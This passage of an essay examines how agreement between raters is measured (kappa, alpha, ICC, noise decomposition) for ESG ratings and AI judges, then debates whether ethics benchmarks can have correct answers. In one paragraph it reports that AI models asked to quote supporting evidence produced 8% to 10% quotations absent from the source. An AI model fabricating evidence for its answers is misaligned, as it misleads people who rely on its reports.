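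AI researchers now run into this problem regularly. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms discussed on social media, two annotators checked an automated system's output. They judged most of it correct, and kappa fell to 0.000 in subsets where one annotator gave the same answer every time. The paper treats the high AC1 as evidence of strong reliability, but an annotator who approves everything hasn't shown that they can spot errors.

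### Krippendorff's alpha

ESG ratings come from more than two agencies, as scores rather than verdicts, and not every agency covers every company. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, can handle all of this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

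For scores, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same company. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data, regardless of company. Alpha is 0 when the two are equal, meaning that raters' scores for the same company differ as much as scores picked at random. The calculation uses whatever pairs exist, so it can handle missing ratings, but it excludes companies with only one rating.

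Anyone using Krippendorff's alpha has to choose how to measure the difference between two ratings. Krippendorff works through an example in which four observers rate 12 items from 1 to 5, with 7 of the 48 ratings missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the numbers are treated as labels, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as quantities. It rises because many of the disagreements are between neighbouring numbers. Artstein and Poesio warn that this flexibility makes alpha harder to interpret, particularly when there is no obvious way to measure distance.

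Alpha also differs from kappa when one rater is harsher than the other. Suppose a human fails 10 companies out of 100 and an AI fails the same 10 plus another 30. Kappa is 0.29, because it calculates chance agreement from each rater's own failure rate. Alpha is 0.20, because it pools the verdicts and calculates the chance agreement between any two raters from the same pool. Both values are valid under their own definitions of chance agreement.

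### Consistency and absolute agreement

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is another measure for numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the items and how much from the raters. It has several versions, and the choice between two of them matters a great deal for AI raters. One measures whether raters put items in the same order with similar gaps between them (consistency), and the other measures whether they give the same scores (absolute agreement).

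For *n* items and *k* raters, let *I* be the variation between the items' average scores, *R* the variation between the raters' average scores, and *E* what is left over. (Each is a "mean square", a standard quantity in the analysis of variance.) Then:

- **Consistency:** (*I* - *E*) / (*I* + (*k* - 1)*E*)
- **Absolute agreement:** (*I* - *E*) / (*I* + (*k* - 1)*E* + *k*(*R* - *E*)/*n*)

If a human rates three companies 1, 2 and 3 and an AI rates them 3, 4 and 5, the mean squares are 2 for companies (*I*), 6 for raters (*R*) and 0 for error (*E*). Consistency is 1, but absolute agreement is only 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.33 because the AI rates every company two points higher.

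*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern using 1,000 counselling conversations, each with one human reply and nine replies from AI models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four AI judges scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all the conversations, then compared each AI judge with the experts. On empathy and helpfulness, consistency ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, but absolute agreement was only 0.29 to 0.74.

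The AI judges' scores were too high. GPT-4o gave an average of 4.78 for empathy, while the experts gave 3.96. This hardly matters to a developer who wants to know which chatbot is the most empathetic. But if the developer releases only chatbots that score at least 4.5, GPT-4o will pass some that the experts would fail. A constant error is fairly easy to correct by subtracting the average difference.

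The high consistency figures are less certain than they look because each judge ranked only nine models. For GPT-4o on empathy, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 0.89. Averaging also removes most of the disagreement about individual conversations, so the figures don't show that the judges can score a single reply well.

Consistency was much lower on safety, between 0.26 and 0.69. Badawi and colleagues suggest that the AI judges may lack specialist knowledge. Another possible reason is that the experts' average safety scores for the nine models all lay between 4.46 and 4.96. This is a numerical version of the prevalence problem, because small disagreements are enough to change the ranking when the models' scores differ so little.

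### How the grading scale changes the result

Agreement between humans and AI also depends on the rating scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six AI models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and could use fractions on every scale. The items came from six collections, one of which consisted of moral choices. The table gives the ICC for absolute agreement between the average human score and the average AI score.

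| Scale | All 150 items | 25 moral items |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 0–10 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 0–100 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The differences are modest, and 25 moral items are too few to conclude that everyone should rate ethics out of five. But a tester who compares two AI raters should use the same scale for both, because a difference in scale may account for part of the gap between them.

The choice of items had a much larger effect. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.91 for judging how similar two sentences are and 0.58 for judging summaries, yet the average gap between human and AI scores was about half a point in both cases. The ICC compares such gaps with the spread of the scores, so the same gap lowers it more when the items all have similar scores. Li and colleagues therefore warn against relying on a pooled figure, which can look excellent while agreement on some kinds of item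 is poor.

### Choosing a coefficient

The right coefficient depends mainly on how many raters there are, whether every rater scores every item, and what kind of rating they give. The following table is based on Caban's recommendations.

| Design | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two fixed raters, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Two fixed raters, ordered grades | Weighted kappa, or alpha for ranks |
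| Two fixed raters, numerical scores | ICC for absolute agreement |
| Three or more raters, fixed or rotating, same number per item, unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more raters, fixed or rotating, same number per item, grades or scores | Alpha, with a matching measure of distance |
| Missing ratings, or a varying number of raters per item | Alpha |

Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to panels of more than two raters by counting the pairs of raters who agree. When three raters split 2–1, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that item is one-third. The ICC also works for larger panels if every rater scores every item, which is how Li and colleagues used it.

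### Level, pattern and occasion noise

A single coefficient shows how much raters disagree but not in what way. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, addresses this by splitting the variation in ratings into several parts. If a group of analysts rate the same companies more than once, their scores vary for four reasons:

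- **Item:** some companies get better scores than others from the analysts as a group.
- **Rater:** some analysts are harsher than others across the board.
- **Rater by item:** an analyst may be unusually hard on one particular company, even allowing for that analyst's general harshness.
- **Occasion:** the same analyst may score the same company differently on another day.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised a similar division in *Noise* (2021), where they call the last three parts level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. An analyst who ignores lobbying adds pattern noise, because this raises the scores of companies with poor lobbying records and doesn't change the others. The rater effect that Berg and colleagues found is also pattern noise, because it concerns an agency's view of a particular company. Systematic disagreement consists of level noise and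 the stable part of pattern noise. The word "noise" suggests that all of this disagreement is unwanted, which is doubtful if the analyst has good reasons for ignoring lobbying.

The split shows which remedy will work. Suppose the variances are 0.50 for item, 0.10 for rater, 0.30 for rater by item and 0.10 for occasion. If *k* raters each score every company *m* times, the reliability of the average is:

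item / (item + rater/*k* + rater by item/*k* + occasion/(*k* × *m*))

One rater who scores each company once has a reliability of 0.50. If the same rater scores everything three times, it rises only to 0.54. Three raters who score each company once reach 0.75 for the same amount of work. (If only the ranking matters, one can leave out the rater term, as in the ICC for consistency.)

An AI that gives the same answer every time may still agree poorly with other raters. Caban had three AI models read 55 research papers and record which agreement coefficient each paper reported. One of them, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, was 98% stable over five runs, but its alpha with Caban's answers was only 0.75. Averaging a hundred runs would have removed only its occasion noise, the variation between runs.

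A tester needs at least two ratings of the same item by the same rater to separate pattern noise from occasion noise, and many studies don't have them. Badawi and colleagues include a judge-by-response term in their statistical model, but they have only one average score per judge and chatbot, so their formulas can't distinguish that term from random error.

### What averaging the agencies achieves

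When raters have an average correlation of *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of the mean of *k* raters:

reliability of the mean = *kr* / (1 + (*k* - 1)*r*)

For the six ESG agencies, with an average correlation of 0.54, the formula gives 3.24 / 3.70, or about 0.88. If six more agencies of the same kind rated the same companies, their average should correlate at about 0.88 with that of the first six. The reliability would be 0.70 with two agencies and 0.78 with three. The formula can also be used to estimate the reliability of a single rater from that of a group's average. On the moral items in Li and colleagues' study, the 12 students' average had a reliability of 0.95 on the 0–5 scale, which implies about 0.61 for a single student.

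Experts who conflict can still produce a stable reference rating, which weakens the sceptic's case. But the formula assumes that the agencies' errors are independent, and averaging won't remove a mistake they all make. Suppose that 0.14 of the 0.54 correlation comes from a shared and undeserved preference for large companies. The average would be just as reproducible, but only about 65% of its variation would reflect real differences in conduct. Adding more agencies could never raise this share above 74%.

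### Thresholds and the ESG agencies

Berg and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.55 for the six agencies. Krippendorff prefers values above 0.8 and regards 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions, so 0.55 is too low by either standard. For rescaled ratings like these, alpha is almost the same as the average correlation, so it isn't independent evidence of disagreement. The rescaling also removes any differences in harshness, so the 0.55 measures consistency rather than absolute agreement.

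The thresholds are conventions, and Kowalska and colleagues describe such cut-offs as somewhat arbitrary. On another popular scale, from the statisticians Landis and Koch, a kappa above 0.61 counts as "substantial". Caban thinks this scale has no special authority for AI and proposes stricter minimums, an alpha of 0.70 for scoring safety or bias and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system may be deployed. If raters can't reach the minimum, as happened when three psychiatrists assessed AI replies about mental health, Caban advises concluding that nobody has specified clearly enough what they should measure.

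That is good advice when the instructions are vague, but it can backfire for questions of value, because a high threshold encourages people to narrow what raters consider. For example, an ESG agency could raise its analysts' alpha by telling them all to ignore lobbying. The ratings would become more reliable but, for anyone who cares about lobbying, less valid.

Caban and the three AI models answered several questions about each of the 55 papers. Their alpha was 0.83 on which coefficient a paper reported, which anyone can look up in its text. It was only 0.54 on whether that coefficient suited the paper's design, which takes interpretation. The same raters read the same papers, so general carelessness is unlikely to explain the gap. The second figure is below Caban's own minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work. Caban published the range across the four raters instead of discarding their answers,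 and their estimates of the share of papers with a missing, unsuitable or incomplete statistic ran from 61% to 84%. This approach also seems better for value-laden ratings that fall below a threshold, where a tester should report each rater's judgment rather than treat the raters as interchangeable.

### How AI researchers report agreement

The 55 papers, published from 2022 to 2026, were about evaluating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Caban found that 26 of them (47%) reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Another five reported only percent agreement, which doesn't correct for chance either, so the count should arguably be 31. Two papers used a suitable coefficient but didn't explain how to interpret it, and 11 did everything right.

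The remaining 11 used a coefficient that didn't fit their design. Five used a plain kappa on ordered grades, which counts near misses as heavily as complete contradictions. Four presented agreement between repeated runs of a single model as agreement between raters, although it measures occasion noise.

These figures don't describe the whole field, because Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate different kinds of failure. Some of the 26 papers also had no raters to compare. SWE-bench, a well-known test of programming ability, applies a fixed rule by running the AI's code to see whether it works, so there is no disagreement to measure. The validity of such tests depends on whether the rule checks the right thing, as with the grader that looked for "Paris".

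When people or AI models do the judging, leaving out the agreement coefficient can hide a serious problem. Caban cites a study by Gurram in which two human annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.84. An automatic text-matching grader agreed with them at only 0.05, barely better than chance. A single AI judge reached 0.57, and a panel of three AI models reached 0.43.

Even a good agreement coefficient doesn't measure whether answers are supported by evidence. Caban asked the three AI models to quote the sentence that supported each answer, and 8% to 10% of the quotations didn't appear in the paper. Some of the answers they were meant to support may still have been correct, but those that matched the other raters' answers raised alpha as much as answers with real evidence did.

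## When disagreement is error and when it is a difference of values

A low alpha shows that raters disagree, but not whether any of them made a mistake. Two analysts may grade the mining company differently because one misread a table or because they want different things from a mine. A tester should correct the misreading before comparing an AI with the analysts, but correcting an analyst's view of what the company owes people living near the mine would mean taking a side in a dispute over values.

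### Five kinds of disagreement

| Kind | Example from company ratings | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | One agency lists a company as a member of the UN Global Compact and another doesn't | Checking the list of members |
| Unclear instructions | Asked to rate "emissions", one analyst uses total tonnes and another uses tonnes per dollar of revenue | A more exact instruction |
| Indeterminate item | Asked whether a mine's safety improved, analysts find that injuries fell by half but deaths rose from none to two | Accepting either verdict |
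| Different values | Two analysts agree on every fact about a tobacco company, but one thinks no seller of cigarettes deserves a good grade | Stating whose standard the grade reflects |
| Inconsistency | An analyst gives the same file 60 points in March and 70 in June, for no reason | Rating it again and averaging |

Unclear instructions and indeterminate items are easy to confuse. The analysts who rated emissions were doing different tasks without knowing it, and one more sentence in the manual would have prevented that. The analysts who rated safety understood the task the same way, but the mine's record fell between the possible answers. A longer manual could settle this case too, but another mine would then fall between the new rules.

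A change of method can look like inconsistency. Some time after 2016, Thomson Reuters revised its method and issued new ratings for earlier years, so a company could have two ratings from one agency for the same year. Because the agency changed its method deliberately, averaging the two ratings would make little sense.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) distinguishes errors, such as slips of attention, from cases where people give their best judgment and still differ. Plank calls these cases "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. In ethics, whether they can all hold is itself disputed.

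The simplest way to tell these kinds of disagreement apart is to discuss the scores with the raters. An analyst who missed a company on the Global Compact's list will change the score when someone points to the entry. An inconsistent analyst won't be able to explain the change from 60 to 70. The analyst who objects to cigarettes will keep the grade and give a reason.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI replies

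In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) went back to the raters. They wrote messages like those that people with mental health problems might send to a chatbot, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the writer described it. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 messages. Three certified psychiatrists then scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote which. The psychiatrists had a rubric that described every score, and had spent 90 minutes practising with it and discussing their differences.

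They still agreed poorly. The table gives the ICC for absolute agreement between single raters. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | -0.20 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | -0.01 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | -0.02 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 0.13 |
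| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed. The psychiatrists' scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 on those about self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention deficit disorder. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the worst category, although the average deviation for replies about hallucinations was also 0.60. The gap between suicide and attention deficit disorder is probably not due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

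The psychiatrists disagreed systematically. A's scores averaged 4.19, B's 3.76 and C's 3.64. They differed most on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply stated the limits of what an AI can do. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, while A gave mostly 3s, 4s and 5s.

In interviews after the scoring, each psychiatrist described a different approach. A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone and was fairly content if it couldn't. B cared most about whether the reader would go on to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure because the person might close the chat. C stressed that a reply that suits one culture may be wrong for another, and that a chatbot has no information about who is reading. C therefore gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A required only that the reply suggest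 professional help and not claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagree because they hold coherent but incompatible philosophies, not because of measurement error. The interviews support this fairly well for boundaries, where C's rule explains C's scores almost completely. But if the rubric had stated whether a reply needs an explicit disclaimer, A and C might have given nearly the same scores while still disagreeing about whether chatbots should have to include one. Their difference in values would then have affected how the rubric was written instead of how replies were scored. The disagreement in scores is therefore partly due to unclear instructions, even though neither psychiatrist was confused.

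Some of the statistics are also less striking than they look. C's scores for boundaries depended little on A's. Jafari and colleagues point out that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C also gave a 2 to 89% of the other replies. A negative alpha can arise just because raters' averages differ, even if no psychiatrist liked what another disliked. If one rater gave every reply a 2, another a 3 and a third a 4, alpha would be about -0.5.

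The evidence on harm is harder to interpret. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor, but later take C's high harm scores (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood) to mean that C saw more danger than the other raters. If 5 was the best score, C saw less danger and thought the replies were safe but inadequate. That view would also be coherent, but it isn't the philosophy the paper attributes to C.

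The disagreement over suicide may also be partly about facts that nobody knows. Psychiatrists are only 54% accurate at predicting suicide risk, according to A. Two psychiatrists could both want above all to keep the user alive and still disagree about which reply would do that. A large enough trial could in principle show which replies lead people to get help, even if, in B's words, "There's no blood test for a good response" today.

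### What a panel of three can show

One panel that disagrees is enough to refute the claim that trained experts with a shared rubric will always agree. For this reason, Jafari and colleagues call their study an existence proof, and they ask others to repeat it with more experts.

Three people are too few to show how common each philosophy is among psychiatrists, or whether the philosophies caused the scores. Only one rater represented each approach, so we can't tell whether C's scores reflect a concern for culture or a general tendency to mark strictly. All three trained in the United States. The confidence interval for the pooled ICC is narrow (0.25 to 0.29) because there were many replies, but it gives little idea of how three other psychiatrists would have scored them.

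Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so the study also can't rule out that individual psychiatrists were inconsistent. C's scores for boundaries were too uniform to be careless, but some of the disagreement on empathy or correctness may be occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments from one time to another. The interviews came after the scoring, so the psychiatrists may have been rationalising scores they had given more intuitively.

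Jafari and colleagues argue that larger panels can't resolve such disagreement. They are right that a larger panel wouldn't make the experts agree, but its average rating would be more stable. If these three psychiatrists are typical of their profession, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that the average of ten psychiatrists' ratings would have a reliability of 0.79 over all factors and 0.49 for boundaries. That average may still be a poor standard, since it may not match any psychiatrist's view of good care.

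### More information can increase disagreement

If experts disagree because they lack information, giving them more should bring them closer together. This seems to hold for credit ratings, where companies with more readable reports are less likely to receive different grades from different agencies. *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019; journal version 2022) found the opposite for ESG ratings.

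One study compared environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics for 5,637 companies in 69 countries from 2004 to 2016. It measured disagreement as the standard deviation of a company's ratings in each year, on a scale of 0 to 100, and measured disclosure using Bloomberg's score for how much ESG information a company publishes. Companies that disclosed more got more conflicting ratings. This also held when the study compared each company with itself in other years, so the pattern isn't just due to large companies publishing more and being harder to rate.

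They then looked at countries and stock exchanges that had made ESG disclosure compulsory. After the new rules took effect, disagreement about the affected companies tended to rise relative to disagreement about companies elsewhere. This is better evidence that disclosure causes disagreement, because the companies hadn't chosen when to publish more.

This is probably because agencies use similar rules of thumb when information is missing. Analysts told Christensen and colleagues that they assume the worst if one company discloses nothing on an issue that matters in its industry, but assume the company is average if nearly every company discloses nothing. A mining company that publishes nothing about injuries may therefore get the same bad score from every agency. Once it publishes its injury rate, each agency has to decide whether the rate is good. If it also publishes deaths and lost working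 days, each has to decide which figure matters most.

The software company Workday expanded its 2015 sustainability report from 54 pages to 98. Thomson Reuters then raised Workday's environmental score, MSCI lowered it and Sustainalytics left it unchanged. In a later summary, Christensen and colleagues add that rating agencies disagree more about outcomes, such as the share of women employed, than about efforts, such as having a diversity policy. Anyone can check whether a policy exists, but agencies need a standard to decide whether 30% is a good share of women.

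An AI that matches the agencies best on companies that disclose little may have learned only how the agencies handle missing data, not how to judge a company's conduct.

These results leave open whether the extra disagreement comes from values or from conventions that nobody feels strongly about, such as the choice of comparison group. *Peer Groups Matter* gives an example from 2014, when MSCI rated 28 metal mining companies 1.14 standard deviations below the average for all companies and S&P rated the same 28 companies 0.12 above it. Random mistakes about individual companies would mostly cancel out over 28 of them, so the two agencies must have treated the industry differently.

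By the paper's own measure, disagreement about industries is 42% as large as disagreement about firms (66% for environmental scores), although the paper calls the two comparable in size. Much of the disagreement about industries seems to come from the agencies' methods. In emissions scores recalculated from closely matching data, differences in how two agencies treated whole industries explained 3.09% of the variation. Applying one agency's scoring method to both reduced this to 1.00%, and also using the same comparison groups reduced it to 0.11%, without anyone changing their mind about pollution.

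*Peer Groups Matter* also found that agencies differ more in how they treat industries when companies disclose less. These differences explained 15% of the variation in ratings for private companies, compared with 5% for public ones, though there were only 65 private companies. This seems to contradict Christensen and colleagues, but both findings could be right, because an agency that knows little about a company has to rely on a default. Agencies will agree if they share a default, such as a bad score for not disclosing, and disagree if each uses its own view of the industry.

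### A statistical test for one standard or several

Interviewing every rater is expensive, and people can be wrong about their own reasons. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical test for whether raters are trying to hit the same target. They start from a model with one true answer per item. For rater *i*, item *j* and occasion *t*:

rating(*i*, *j*, *t*) = truth(*j*) + difficulty(*j*) + tendency(*i*) + slip(*i*, *j*, *t*)

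Difficulty is error that an item causes for every rater, as when a mine's annual report is confusing. Tendency is level noise, such as a rater's general harshness, and a slip is occasion noise. For verdicts such as pass or fail, a standard curve converts the sum into the probability that the rater gives the correct answer.

To allow for several truths, Chew and colleagues replace truth(*j*) with:

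truth(*i*, *j*) = truth(*j*) + interpretation(*i*, *j*)

Interpretation is the stable difference between one rater's view of an item and the shared view. Raters can still make mistakes in this version, but only by failing to express their own views. For example, C would make a mistake by giving a 4 for boundaries to a reply without a disclaimer.

As with pattern noise and occasion noise, one round of ratings can't separate interpretation from slips. The test therefore needs a second round, in which raters judge whether each other's answers are acceptable. The chance that judge *k* accepts rater *i*'s answer on item *j* depends on four things:

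log-odds of acceptance = constant + rater(*i*) + judge(*k*) + item(*j*) + pair(*i*, *k*)

The pair term is positive if a judge accepts a rater's answers more often than the judge's strictness and the rater's quality would predict. If there is one truth, most of the variation should come from the items, because some are hard for everybody, whereas if there are several, the rater and pair terms should vary much more than the items.

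In a study by Chew and colleagues, four annotators decided whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four judged all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. They accepted about 90%. The variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for raters.

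Chew and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that several truths describe the task better than one. By their formula, the rater and pair variances should be much larger than the item variance, but together they are about a quarter of it. The largest variance is between judges, which shows that some were more lenient than others, but a lenient judge and a strict one may still agree on the right answer. The pairs also include each annotator judging their own work, so some of the pair variance may come from people finding their own reasoning convincing.

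Another of their results is better evidence that an item can have more than one correct answer. Annotators had nine times the odds of departing from the consensus answer on ambiguous items as on clear ones, partly because the researchers used the annotations to identify the ambiguous items. But annotators' odds of later rejecting their own answer were about a third lower on ambiguous items. If those items had only confused them, they would probably have rejected their answers more often.

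The test works only if a design with few raters can separate all these influences, which is doubtful with four people. It also can't show why two raters accept each other's answers. They may share values, but they may also have had the same training or use the same bad shortcut. Chew and colleagues accept this and treat the pattern as evidence, not proof, that several views are valid.

### Cultural consensus theory

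Anthropologists faced a similar problem decades earlier. A researcher who asks villagers which illnesses are contagious may not know what the village believes or which villagers know those beliefs best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from the answers alone.

The simplest version uses true-or-false questions. Each person knows the answer with some probability, called their competence, and otherwise guesses. Two people with competences *c* and *d* give the same answer with probability (1 + *cd*)/2, so doubling their match rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of their competences.

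Suppose three analysts each pass or fail many companies. The first and second agree on 86% of them, the first and third on 77%, and the second and third on 74%. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.81, the square of the first analyst's competence, which is therefore 0.9. The others' competences are 0.8 and 0.6. The tester can work out how reliable each analyst is without knowing any correct verdicts, and can then give more weight to the most reliable.

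This directly challenges the idea that a tester can learn nothing from experts who disagree, but it depends on three assumptions. All the raters must share one set of correct answers, they must reach their answers independently, and each rater's competence must be about the same on every question.

The match rates provide a check on the first assumption. People who share a set of answers should never match less often than chance, so the negative correlation between Sustainalytics and Moody's on lobbying suggests that those agencies don't share a standard there. More generally, a single factor, competence, should account for nearly all of the pattern in the match rates. A second strong factor suggests two groups with different answers. Three raters are too few for a proper test, because three match rates and three unknown competences can nearly always be made to fit. Four raters give six match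 rates for four unknowns. (*Culture as Consensus* also reports good results with as few as four people, in familiar subjects.)

Even when the model fits, the "correct" answer is only the one the group believes. Analysts who all trusted the same false emissions report would receive high competence scores.

### From disagreement to no correct verdict

Suppose that a test finds several standards. The sceptic may then say that there is nothing for an AI to get right. As a philosophical argument, this runs:

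1. Competent and informed experts persistently disagree about some ethical questions.
2. If those questions had correct answers, such experts would have come to agree.
3. So those questions have no correct answers.

ESG ratings are weak evidence that experts with the same information can disagree because their values differ, since the agencies use different data and comparison groups. The psychiatrists read the same replies, but each had to imagine who was receiving them and might have imagined someone different. Long-running disputes in moral philosophy are better examples, because the two sides can share all the facts and still disagree. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, would push one person off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five. Followers of Immanuel Kant would refuse, because pushing the person uses them merely as a means.

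Moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, reject line 2. Geologists disagreed for half a century about whether continents move, though there was a correct answer all along. J. L. Mackie, a leading opponent of realism, agreed in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that disagreement alone does not show that there are no moral facts. He argued instead that different ways of life explain the differences between moral codes better than moral facts that most societies have failed to see. For example, people seem to approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than living that way because they first perceived that monogamy is right.

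Realists can answer that self-interest and upbringing distort moral judgment far more than they distort geology, so we should expect slow progress. Russ Shafer-Landau added in *Ethics as Philosophy* (2006) that philosophers also disagree persistently about whether moral facts exist. If lasting disagreement showed that a question has no correct answer, the sceptic's own position couldn't be correct either. This seems a good reply to line 2 as it stands. Mackie's version is harder to answer, because a realist still needs to explain who is making the mistake, and nobody has identified a bias that would account for the difference between A and C.

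Another response concerns how confident each person should be, rather than who is right. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga imagines two equally good judges of a horse race who disagree about which horse won, and argues that each should think the other just as likely to be right. Thomas Kelly had argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that this view ignores the evidence. If one person has reasoned well and the other badly, the one who reasoned well needn't give way just because the other disagrees.

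Elga also noted that moral disputes differ from disputes about horse races. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither side regards the other as equally reliable on the subject. A and C could discount each other's judgments for the same reason. An outsider with no stake in either philosophy has less reason to be confident in one over the other, and so does an AI developer who must choose between them.

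Relativists hold that moral verdicts are correct or incorrect only relative to a framework. In *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity* (1996), a debate with Judith Jarvis Thomson, Gilbert Harman compared this to motion, since a passenger can be at rest relative to a train and moving relative to the ground. A and C could then both be right, and a tester could check an AI against either framework. But if both are right, it is hard to see what they disagree about, even though a chatbot must either show a disclaimer or not and both psychiatrists have a view on which it should do.

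Pluralists think there are several real values with no fixed rate of exchange between them. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), listed duties such as keeping promises and preventing harm, and gave no complete ranking for cases where they conflict. On this view, analysts can reasonably disagree about how to rate a mine with excellent safety and a polluted river, but they can't reasonably prefer one mine to another that is better in every respect. Pluralism fits the ESG evidence well, because it allows for both the many disputed companies and the 23 that all six agencies put in the bottom fifth. It also lets a tester count some verdicts as errors, because they are wrong under any reasonable weighting of the values.

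### The case against ethics benchmarks

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI is. A benchmark is a set of test items and a way to score the answers. Their main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

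Critics object that survey data on driving dilemmas describe what people say they would choose, which doesn't establish what a car *ought* to do. In their view, an AI that matches the data has matched only the respondents' opinions. The critics also think researchers misuse moral dilemmas, which philosophers invented to bring out conflicts between principles and which "have no right answer, by design".

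LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a moral benchmark needs correct answers, and so assumes both that moral realism is true and that we can find out what the moral facts are. Many philosophers deny the first assumption. Emotivists such as A. J. Ayer held that "lying is wrong" expresses a feeling and is neither true nor false. According to Mackie's error theory, such claims are all false because they assert moral facts that don't exist. LaCroix and Luccioni argue only that AI researchers aren't entitled to take realism for granted, not that it is mistaken.

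Their last argument would apply even if moral realism were true. An AI in use will encounter countless rare situations that no test includes, and in ethics, rare cases can be disastrous. They recommend talking about an AI's "values" instead of its "ethics", because this leads people to ask whose values they are.

These arguments work well against a developer who claims that a model is 89% ethical, but less well against more modest benchmarks. The gap between "is" and "ought" means that one can't deduce the right verdict from what experts say, but expert opinion can still be evidence, as it is in medicine. A tester would need some reason to trust the experts, which a poll of the general public doesn't provide. Also, not every benchmark assumes that moral facts exist. An AI can apply an agency's published standard correctly or incorrectly either way, and LaCroix and Luccioni's own proposal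 seems to require tests of that kind.

Benchmarks also don't have to consist of dilemmas. LaCroix and Luccioni acknowledge that rival moral theories often recommend the same action, and a test could use only cases where they agree. Such a test would still omit rare situations, but it could detect clear failures, just as a driving examiner can fail a candidate for running a red light without seeing them drive in every kind of weather.

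## Whose ratings count and how they are combined

A tester who wants to check for more than clear failures also needs reference ratings for disputed cases, and so must decide whose ratings to use and how to combine them.

### What makes someone an expert on an ethical question

An engineer may know whether a mine's waste dam is likely to burst, and a philosopher may be good at spotting when an analyst has treated two similar mines differently for no reason. Both are useful on a panel, but neither skill gives anyone the right to choose the standard everyone else must use. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), an essay for Cato Unbound, the political philosopher David Estlund criticizes the assumption that expertise confers authority, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to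 expertise. *Political Authority and Expertise* argues that expertise can ground authority, but concedes that complex political issues often lack robust enough experts.

Factual expertise is the easiest kind to check, because predictions, such as whether a dam will burst, can be compared with what happens, while moral expertise is harder to check. Elster (2023), in *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts*, defines a moral expert as someone more likely than a non-expert to be right about moral matters. Elster finds it plausible that such people exist, since training in ethics, time to think and long experience of hard cases should all help.

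Moral experts are hard to identify because nobody can check an ethicist's verdicts, or an ESG agency's, against later events. One suggestion, which Elster takes from the philosopher David Enoch, is to see which of them agree with you on questions you have already thought through. A tester who picked raters this way would mostly find people who share the tester's values.

Philosophers are divided about their own expertise. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it, but they disagreed about what it consists of. In interviews for *Philosophers in research ethics committees*, however, philosophers who sit on such committees did not see themselves as ethics experts, though they thought their background was useful.

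### Order effects in philosophers' verdicts

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of moral dilemmas affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. If moral philosophers are better judges than other people, irrelevant details such as order should influence them less.

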